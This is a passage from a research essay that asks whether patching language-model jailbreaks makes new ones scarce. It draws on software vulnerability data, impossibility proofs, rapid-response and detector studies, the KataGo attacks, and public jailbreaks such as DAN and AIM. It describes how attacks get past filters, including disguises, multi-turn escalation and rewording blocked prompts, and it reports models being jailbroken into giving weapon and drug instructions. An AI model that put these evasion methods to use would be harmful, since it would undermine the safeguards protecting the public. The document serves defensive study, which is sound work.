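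For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. They also cite Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, which went unnoticed for about three years until Google and a Finnish company separately found it within a few days of each other. A new tool or a recent discovery nearby may prompt different people to look in the same place. A newly found flaw is therefore more likely to be found again soon than the yearly average suggests, and a patch that takes a month may come too late.

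### What a central fix saves

Slow depletion is worse for installed software than for a hosted AI model, because each patch takes longer to reach users. Android, for example, is built on the Linux kernel, a program that controls a device's hardware and memory. When Linux developers fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code at once, but Google then has to add the fix to its own versions of the kernel, and phone makers have to include it in an update.

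In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how long fixes took to reach the monthly kernel versions, or branches, that Google maintains for Android. The median was 21.5 days in the 201 cases where the fix had arrived, and at least 71.4 days when they included branches still waiting for a fix. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, but that figure comes from only eight pairings of a flaw with a phone, so the typical delay could be quite different. It also excludes phones that had not received the fix by the end of the study.

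Long delays between a fix and its announcement aren't new. In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019) compared the dates of fixes by Linux developers with the dates on which Google announced the same fixes for Android. The average gap was 324.9 days, and for parts made by the chip company Qualcomm it was 307.8 days. A few very slow cases can raise an average a great deal, and these figures don't show whether Android has become faster since.

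Organisations often wait to install a patch because it might break something else. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimated the risk of waiting by comparing update schedules with more than 350 campaigns by professional hacking groups. The odds of being compromised were 4.9 times as high for an organisation that waited a month as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months. Even an organisation that always updated immediately could have been compromised in 14% to 33% of attacks.

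A developer that hosts its own AI model avoids most of these delays, but that doesn't make the supply of jailbreaks any smaller.

### Proofs about language models

Researchers have tried to prove that some attacks on language models will always remain possible. Each proof assumes an idealised model or filter and shows what no developer could achieve under those conditions. The proofs are useful for judging whether the supply of jailbreaks could run out, but they don't measure how much work an attack would take.

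#### Suppressed behaviours

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. Training can make the bad component very unlikely to appear, but the paper assumes that its share of the mixture stays above zero. It also assumes that the two components' text differs enough for a passage to show which component it resembles.

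Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, and that the probability of success rises with the length of the prompt. The reason is that a language model continues text in the way that best fits what came before. Each sentence typical of the bad component makes it more likely that the bad component will write the continuation. If each sentence is k times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one, the odds of bad behaviour after n sentences are roughly

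s × kⁿ

where s is the bad component's original share.

If that share is one in a million and k is 3, thirteen sentences raise the probability of bad behaviour to about 61%. If the developer retrains the model until the behaviour is a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the attacker needs only six more sentences to get above 50%. These numbers are invented, but it follows from the proof that the number of sentences needed grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer.

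The proof doesn't apply if the developer removes the behaviour completely, as Moonshot tried to do by leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It is also unclear how closely real models resemble a mixture of two components. Even if the resemblance is close, the proof doesn't show how long an attacker would take to find the right sentences. It also covers only the model, and a separate safety classifier might detect a long run of suspicious sentences and block the conversation before it reached the necessary length.

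#### Censorship by meaning

Many developers therefore check what goes into and comes out of the model. In *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues examine the limits of such checks. They assume that the model follows instructions well enough to process text in complicated ways, and that a user can do further work on the answers.

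They first consider a filter that has to judge what an answer means. An answer may be a computer program, and by Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular way. A filter therefore can't be right about every possible answer. A capable model could also encode an answer so that the user can read it but the filter can't.

Glukhov and colleagues show that a user can sometimes get forbidden information from permitted answers. For example, suppose a company's chatbot may not reveal the total budget but may tell employees what any one department spends. An employee who asks about every department can add up the figures to get the total. No single answer breaks the rule, so a filter that checks answers one at a time would not block any of them.

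These results rule out a perfect filter, but a filter can be useful without being perfect. Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs, and a filter might still catch nearly all the requests that attackers make. A developer can also block any text its filter can't read, although this would block more harmless text too. A user who assembles an answer from harmless parts has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, which may be easy for a list of budgets and very hard for a novice attempting a dangerous laboratory project. The proofs don't measure how much time or skill either task takes.

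#### Filters with less computing power

A filter has to check every request, so a developer usually wants it to be much cheaper and faster than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues ask whether such a filter can always distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues base their answer on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a certain amount of computation. Such a puzzle is like a parcel with a lock that takes ten minutes to open. A guard with ten seconds for each parcel can't find out what is inside, but the recipient has time to open it. They prove that if such puzzles exist, there are language models for which an attacker can easily make harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from harmless ones. They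 also describe a setting in which no efficient filter can reliably pick out harmful answers. They conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone, and that safety has to come partly from the model's own judgment.

A two-tier system can still have this problem. OpenAI, for instance, uses a fast classifier to select which conversations a second, stronger model examines. If the classifier can't distinguish a disguised prompt from an ordinary one, the prompt may never reach the second model.

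However, Ball and colleagues prove only that some models are vulnerable, and a model that people use may not be one of them. To be vulnerable, it would have to solve the puzzle reliably and then act on what it found. The proof also depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions. If a developer gave its filter as much computing power as its model, the filter could solve the puzzle too, but each request would take much more computation. A developer could also reject prompts that contain long stretches of random-looking text, but an attacker might then look for a better disguise.

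#### An endless supply can still be expensive

Together, these proofs make it unlikely that a developer could patch every jailbreak in a capable general-purpose model. Anthropic also considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. But jailbreaks could still become too hard to find to be worth the effort, just as nobody mines the gold in the sea because extracting it would cost more than it is worth. If every patch made the next jailbreak harder to find, attackers might eventually find so few that a model had no known working jailbreak most of the time, even though an unlimited number existed in principle.

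The proofs are compatible with that outcome, and with a much worse one in which finding a new jailbreak always takes just an afternoon. A developer can't use them to predict which will happen, because they don't model the attacker's search.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Some lessons from software probably carry over to AI models. In both cases, many people search the same product, and they tend to find the easiest flaws early. A fall in reports may mean that flaws are running out, or only that people have stopped looking. New versions can also bring new flaws, so a developer that keeps adding abilities to its model may introduce flaws as fast as it fixes them.

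OpenBSD's record is less encouraging for AI developers than it first appears. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years, so the benefits of old fixes could accumulate. An AI developer may replace its model much sooner. Retraining can change many of the model's behaviours at once, and an old jailbreak may stop working while a new one appears. The developer can train the next model and its classifiers on past jailbreaks, but how much this helps depends on whether the new model's weaknesses resemble the old ones.

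Deciding what counts as one flaw is also harder for AI models than for software. Software researchers can usually check whether two reports concern the same lines of code, though Ozment and Schechter found it difficult to decide when related reports should count as one. Two jailbreaks may look completely different but exploit the same weakness in a model, or look almost identical but need separate patches. Without knowing which is true, researchers can't properly measure how often people rediscover the same flaw.

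Anthropic considers jailbreaks harder to patch than software flaws. The proof by Wolf and colleagues suggests another reason why this may be true. Training a model to refuse a jailbreak may make the dangerous answer rarer without making it impossible.

For these reasons, the slow depletion of OpenBSD's flaws can't be used to predict how quickly jailbreaks will become scarce. A more direct method is to patch a model against one jailbreak and then try others on it.

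## Experiments on whether one fix stops the next attack

How broad a patch seems depends heavily on who chooses the attacks used to test it. A patch often stops nearly all the attacks that researchers choose in advance, but it may stop very few from an attacker who can probe the patched model and keep whatever works.

### Rapid response

Early research on jailbreaks mostly looked for a safeguard that would withstand every attack. By 2024 this search was going badly, and outsiders had broken some of the best new defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and use each one to block others of the same kind. The daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is an example of this approach.

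A developer may see only one or two examples of a new jailbreak technique before it has to respond, and a classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to block only that prompt. Peng and colleagues therefore generate more examples so that the classifier can learn to recognise the technique. They use a language model to summarise how an observed jailbreak works and write a similar one with a different request. They make 1,000 such attempts for each technique.

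Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six jailbreak techniques. Some disguise the harmful request, one leads up to it over several messages, and one uses an AI model to rewrite the prompt until it works. Each technique has a familiar version, which the developer has seen, and an unfamiliar variant, such as the same kind of disguise in a different code. The researchers gave each defence a few successful familiar prompts, then tested it on both versions with harmful requests that did not appear in training. They ran the tests on three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, each behind a classifier that checks incoming prompts.

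They compared five ways of turning the examples into a patch:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the classifier further on the attacks and on harmless requests | Best on both familiar and unfamiliar versions |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match patterns written by a language model | Strong on familiar versions, much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
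| Similarity classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on those | Much weaker on unfamiliar versions |
| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five known attacks most like the new prompt | Lost less on unfamiliar versions than text patterns did |
| Added reminder | Adds a sentence to the user's message that steers the model away from the attack | Sometimes better on unfamiliar versions than on familiar ones |

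With one observed example of each technique, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6% (about 15-fold). Text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they worked poorly when the wording changed, probably because they depend on wording.

Without any copies of the examples, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded about 12% of the time, counting both versions. With 1,000 attempts at copying each technique, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time, even though some copies were poor. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a request for a device to warn the community of an emergency. Using the strongest language model to write the copies, instead of the weakest, cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement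 wasn't steady from one model to the next. A developer can therefore use computing power to make a patch block a somewhat wider range of attacks, without waiting for more attacks to occur.

#### The cost in harmless requests

All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system did. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to refuse the same share of harmless training requests as before. They considered the increases acceptable.

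Over-blocking could be worse in practice. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the classifier was trained on requests from the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the good result. Moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, so it probably contained few harmless requests that looked dangerous. Real traffic contains such requests, and Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 blocked harmless coding work more often.

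#### How unfamiliar the variants were

Every unfamiliar variant belonged to a technique that the developer had already seen. Some were also close to other training examples. For instance, the new version of one technique added disguises that the familiar version of another already used. The 93.6% is therefore an estimate of breadth within known jailbreak families, and breadth against a new family could be much lower.

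No one adapted the attacks to the retrained classifiers. Peng and colleagues did adapt one technique to the original classifier, which had blocked every attempt to use it. They added one sentence to each message, and the attack got through. They warn that attackers who know how a developer responds to jailbreaks may be able to design new ones that get around the response.

The method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the user has the answer. If nobody notices a jailbreak, the developer has no example to copy. Peng and colleagues suggest rewards for reports and better monitoring, which would help most if well-meaning people tend to find the same jailbreaks as malicious ones. Low rates of rediscovery in ordinary software give some reason to doubt that they do.

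### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how long a patch stays useful. They sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 by date, and trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks using the first month's data. The classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because newer jailbreaks had gradually replaced the ones it was trained on.

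Regular retraining removed nearly all of this decay. When set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one retrained every week caught 99.7%. After the first month, the retraining took no human labour. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels, treating them all as correct. A detector retrained on human labels did no better.

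Training a detector on its own verdicts works only if jailbreaks change slowly. Somebody who sees a child every week always recognises her, but somebody who has only an old photograph may eventually fail to. The detector also needs a good start. When Piet and colleagues used one week of labelled data instead of a month, and allowed the detector to block 0.3% of harmless requests, the results were worse:

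| How the detector was updated | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% |
| Monthly, on its own verdicts | 95.6% |
| Weekly, on its own verdicts | 97.3% |
| Weekly, on human labels | 99.8% |

Updating the detector every month using its own verdicts was hardly better than not updating it. A developer with little data on a new kind of attack would probably need people to check at least some of the examples.

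#### Attacks of a different kind

Piet and colleagues then tested the detector on two automated jailbreak methods that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Its training on ten months of human-written jailbreaks generalized very little to machine-written ones.

They built a separate monitor for such cases, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model's answer seems harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others of different kinds and sends the resulting prompts to a second model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the original prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the successful prompts from one of the two new methods and 79% from the other.

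This monitor can't replace the detector. It takes too much compute to run on every request, it works only after the model has answered, and it misses narrow jailbreaks because those stop working when the request changes. However, it could find new techniques sooner and supply the examples that rapid response needs. This would probably be very useful, because in the race model hidden flaws can make up most of the live ones.

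#### Partly simulated traffic

AI companies don't share their users' conversations, so Piet and colleagues simulated part of the traffic. They took 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which worked, and drew ten a day at random. About half the draws imitated novices, who choose popular jailbreaks, and the rest imitated experienced users, who choose those that are gaining votes. This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, so each of the 76 appears about 40 times on average, each time with a different harmful request. In a typical week, most of the jailbreaks the retrained detector received had probably appeared before.

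The simulation also leaves out any early period when only a few people were using a jailbreak. Each jailbreak enters the simulated traffic on the day its vote total peaked, which the researchers treat as its first appearance. The data therefore show how well a detector keeps up with jailbreaks that have become popular, but not how long it takes to catch one that has not.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and they leave out jailbreaks that take several messages. Their data contain one jailbreak for every five harmless requests, but jailbreaks would be far rarer on a real service. If 100 out of a million requests were jailbreaks, a detector with the same error rates would catch nearly all 100 but also block about 1,000 harmless requests.

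### Go programs that were retrained and beaten again

Jailbreak experiments can be hard to interpret, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and because a developer can make almost any model safer by making it refuse more. The board game Go avoids both problems, because each game has a winner and making a program harder to exploit doesn't inherently make it play worse. The best programs are also stronger than human champions, so general weakness can't explain their losses to a much weaker player.

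KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Researchers trained other programs to find its weaknesses, and one of these attackers won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers patched this flaw by adding a fixed rule that prevented KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own territory.

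The rule against early passing fully fixed one flaw, but a new attacker then beat the patched program by exploiting another that the rule did not affect. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it before KataGo reacted to the danger. This attacker plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it, but it won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo network at a superhuman setting.

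#### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The simplest was to train KataGo on the ring attack. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and in December 2022 its developer began starting some of these games from positions that already contained a ring. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the retrained program won 94.1% of its games against the original attacker, even without looking ahead.

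A later version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The attacker still used a slight variant of the ring attack. Another attacker found a new flaw, which the researchers named the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in an exchange that would normally let it capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

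Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved program. The final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but still lost many games to the newest one and to a separately trained attacker.

For their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small patches, so it might have been unable to recognise a large ring. They built a strong Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This program also lost to the ring attack. At one setting, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

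The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move. Search is measured in visits, which are roughly the number of future positions it evaluates. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
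| Trained on the two attacks above as well, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. The defences helped, since the original attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the separate attacker in the nine-round experiment won 4% at that setting. But every defence left a flaw that an attacker could exploit in a large share of games at some superhuman or near-superhuman setting.

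#### Who had the cheaper task

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. *Adversarial policies in Go* likewise describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". A developer who learned of every attack immediately could therefore keep up with a modest amount of computing power.

However, building the last-round attacker took only 26% as much computing power as building the whole program it beat, and the separate attacker took less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. That is right for a program that stays fixed while attackers work on it, as KataGo did in these tests. The balance could be different if the defender kept learning from the attacker's games, an approach they suggest for future research.

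#### Why the fixes didn't carry over

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Ring positions differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the room each group has left, and these combine into an enormous number of cases. An attacker that has found one winning case has no reason to look for another, so each attacker reveals one or two flaws and leaves many others undiscovered.

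Human players see these cases as minor variations on one idea, and Tseng and colleagues found them all easy for people to defend against. KataGo apparently never learned the general idea. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so it has had little training on them. The comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network instead learned a simpler way to judge whether stones are safe, which works more than 99.9% of the time. Training on some rings can correct how KataGo judges those rings without replacing the faulty method.

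Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the type of network KataGo uses with a transformer. In a test on 24 games that the ring attacker had played, the attack's success rate was 70.44% against an ordinary network and 23.91% against the combined one. They did not train a new attacker against the combined network, so the lower figure measures only how well it handles the old attack.

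Tseng and colleagues also suggested training a program against many different opponents, so that its training covers strange strategies before an attacker uses them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained this way were harder for a specially trained opponent to exploit, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

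The comparison with a hosted language model is imperfect because the Go attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, with nobody watching for them. A company can notice an account that makes thousands of strange requests and change the model before the attacker finishes searching. But Go allows only a few hundred moves at each turn, while a user can write almost anything to a language model. If developers couldn't fix one well-understood flaw in a Go program by training on examples, they should not expect a few examples to fix a whole family of jailbreaks.

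### Why tests on fixed attacks overstate patch breadth

Published defences for language models have shown the same gap between old and new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90%, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

A fixed attack is one chosen before the patch existed. Testing a patch on such attacks shows little about whether it will stop new ones. The developer may have trained on the same attacks or similar ones. Even if not, the attacks were designed to get past an earlier set of safeguards and have not been adapted to the new one. Nasr and colleagues point out that many researchers nevertheless test their defences against old prompts, or against general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power.

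A fixed test also measures how often attacks fail, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a jailbreak has 1,000 possible variants and a patch stops 950 of them. In a test of 100 random variants, about 95 would fail. But an attacker who tries variants at random will need only about 20 attempts to find one that works, and can then reuse it until the developer notices. If the 50 variants that still work have something in common, such as unusual length, an attacker who spots this may need only two or three attempts.

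If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, the rate in Rapid Response, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 53 attempts. How serious an obstacle that is depends on the time and effort each attempt takes. A program can make 53 attempts in minutes, while a person who has to invent each one may give up. A developer that hosts its own model may also ban the account after a dozen failures.

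The Go results show how large the error can be. Someone who knew only that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker would have concluded that the patch would stop almost every attack.

Many people who jailbreak a model copy a prompt from a website, as the simulated novices in Piet and colleagues' data do, and may not know how to alter it. Testing a patch on a fixed set of known jailbreaks is still a fair measure of how well it stops these people, but a poor measure of how well it stops the specialists who write new prompts. A patch can therefore work very well for a few weeks and then fail against everyone at once when a specialist publishes a new variant.

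To estimate how broadly a patch protects against expert attackers, researchers have to measure how long experts take to break the patched system. The same experts should also have attacked the system before the patch, because otherwise a difference in times may reflect the attackers' skill instead of the patch. Developers' retests of patched models with expert teams come closer to this design than any of the benchmarks.

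### What a patch changes

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that exploitation gives an agent a reason to repair inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. If it has an apple, a trader can sell it a cherry, then a banana, and then the apple again. The agent ends up with the same fruit and three pennies less, and the trader can start over. An agent that understands this would do better to change its preferences so they are no longer circular.

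A language model may refuse a plain request but grant it inside a bedtime story, and attackers exploit this inconsistency. After a patch, the system refuses both. The developer decides what to change, and a successful jailbreak harms other people rather than the model, so the pressure on the model is less similar than it may seem.

Developers often patch a flaw without changing the model. In Rapid Response, all five defences altered the classifier or the text around the model. Piet and colleagues likewise treat the model as fixed and update only the detector. These changes make the system as a whole more consistent without making the model itself more consistent. KataGo's rule against early passing similarly prevented a bad move without improving the network's judgement.

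Retraining does change the model, so it could support Omohundro's argument. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request in one disguise, and the model then also refuses it in disguises it wasn't trained on. If it still answers harmless requests that look similar, and attackers who adapt to it fail even with every filter switched off, the best explanation would be that exploitation had led to a model with more consistent preferences. The support would be stronger if the model had found the inconsistency itself and helped to remove it.

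Retraining would not support the argument if the model only learned to recognise the disguises in its training data, as KataGo seems to have done with rings. It also would not support the argument if the model became harder to exploit by refusing everything that looked vaguely suspicious, because refusing too much is also a fault.

A system can also be exploitable without having inconsistent preferences. KataGo's goal was always to win, and it lost because it misjudged the position. A jailbroken model may also have misjudged the purpose of a request. If so, retraining corrects a mistake about the world, and Omohundro's argument about preferences doesn't apply.

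Even a broad and lasting repair would only partly fit the argument. The agent with the fruit could break its circle at any point, and its losses give it a reason to break the circle wherever it occurs. A developer, by contrast, chooses which of the model's inconsistencies to remove and in which direction. It has good reason to fix one that helps people build weapons, but it may leave one that harms nobody, even if that one is easy to exploit.

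## Public jailbreaks since 2022

Users began posting jailbreaks soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have since collected well over a thousand of them. These prompts came from people trying to get past the safeguards in place at the time, whereas in laboratory tests researchers usually choose the attacks. The collected prompts give some idea of how long a jailbreak keeps working and whether old ones come back.

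### The DAN prompts

In the best-known early jailbreak, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI blocked one version, users wrote another and gave it a new number. Some versions added pressure, for instance by telling the character that it would lose points for each refusal.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of the DAN role-play prompt. The older versions worked less often, which the paper attributes to OpenAI noticing and banning them. The newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. Later versions may also have been better written, which would explain part of the difference. Either way, OpenAI had evidently not found a patch broad enough to stop the role-play idea itself.

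### Who wrote jailbreaks and how long they circulated

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. It classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing an average of nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to attacking newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

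Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups circulated for 42 days on average, and the 11 larger groups for 208 days. The group containing the original DAN prompt and its close variants appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading in October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

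Five jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay on a website long after a developer has blocked it, so the 240 days don't measure how long the jailbreak worked. To find out when a jailbreak stopped working, researchers have to try it on successive versions of a model.

### Old prompts on newer versions

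In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against AIM, the jailbreak with the most votes on the website JailbreakChat. AIM asks the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. They combined it with 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and judged the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March but only 31% in June. GPT-3.5, from the same developer, hardly improved over those three months.

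Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 larger groups, on three versions of GPT-3.5. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes a similar test that also included new prompts, which an automated method wrote separately for each version. The table shows the success rates on GPT-3.5.

| Jailbreaks | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, tested by Chen and colleagues | 100% | 96% | Not tested |
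| Average of 55 public prompts, tested by Shen and colleagues | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of those 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Hand-written prompts in *All in How You Ask for It* | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Prompts written afresh for each version | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Popular jailbreaks kept working on GPT-3.5 for at least three months, and many stopped working during the next five. The two November averages differ greatly, probably because the researchers used different prompts and questions. Prompts written for the new version worked about as well as the old ones once had, so the updates had made old attacks less useful without making new ones much harder to find.

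The November version seemed to recognise the old prompts by their wording. When Shen and colleagues put a harmless sum, 1 + 1, inside a blocked jailbreak, the model refused to answer. Old jailbreaks now worked less well than asking directly, which got answers to 41.6% of the same forbidden questions. But small changes to the wording restored much of their effect. Altering a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and a prompt typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat its earlier rate.

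*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks in early 2024. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR became less effective after an update around 16 February. PAIR uses an AI model to read each refusal and rewrite the prompt. Results on GPT-4 were steadier.

The largest collection of conversations suggests that ordinary users haven't become more sophisticated. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. In the WildChat data, which they used to study changes over time, users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates and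 question the idea of an escalating arms race.

This conclusion is less secure because they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only when software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. A polite request for a dangerous procedure wouldn't count. In Shen and colleagues' tests, only 0.01% of the answers to the original DAN group were toxic, so a toxicity rating would probably miss nearly all of that group's successes.

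### From release to first public jailbreak

By 2025, security companies and well-known hackers were attacking each major model as soon as it came out. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* describes one case. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* covers claims about GPT-5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak claim, made shortly before Fable 5 was suspended.

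| Model and release date | Who claimed the jailbreak | Time after release | What the model provided | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | NeuralTrust, a security company | Two days | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail in 67% of attempts, methamphetamine in 50% and toxic substances in 30% | SecurityWeek quoted none |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | NeuralTrust | Within a day | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail, after three messages | OpenAI said it was continually improving its safeguards and did not dispute the claim |
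| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Tenable, a security company | Within a day | A Molotov cocktail recipe, after four messages | The same statement |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator | Within three days | Answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Anthropic disputed it, saying that some answers came from other models and the rest were general public information |

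A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and gave it a safety score of 13.6%. The score rose to 57.1% when SPLX added basic safety instructions to the conversation, as a customer building a product on the model might.

Reports sometimes give the time the attackers took instead. According to Android Authority (2025), the South Korean company Aim Intelligence jailbroke Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes and obtained detailed instructions for creating the smallpox virus, and material on sarin gas and explosives. If the instructions were accurate, that would be far more serious than a petrol bomb recipe. But Gizbot noted that the company had published neither its prompts nor its full results, so outsiders couldn't check.

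These times are hard to compare with the work a developer does before release. OpenAI said that internal and external red teams had spent about 5,000 hours on GPT-5, yet outsiders needed only a day to jailbreak it, partly because so many people try at once. If 10,000 people attack a new model, and each would need an average of 20 days of continuous, random searching to jailbreak it, the first should succeed after about three minutes. If the model were ten times harder to jailbreak, the first success should still come within half an hour.

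The time to the first jailbreak depends heavily on how popular a model is, and it leaves out work done before release. NeuralTrust used two techniques to jailbreak Grok 4. It had described one itself in June 2025, and Microsoft had described the other in April 2024, so NeuralTrust spent most of the two days it took applying known ideas to a new model.

### Whether old techniques return

Jailbreakers often reuse techniques. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports that NeuralTrust reused one of its Grok 4 techniques on GPT-5. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny used the same basic approach on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS, and had jailbroken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. Testers from the British institute also used an attack that was already public when they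 broke one model in ten minutes, as one of them recalled in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

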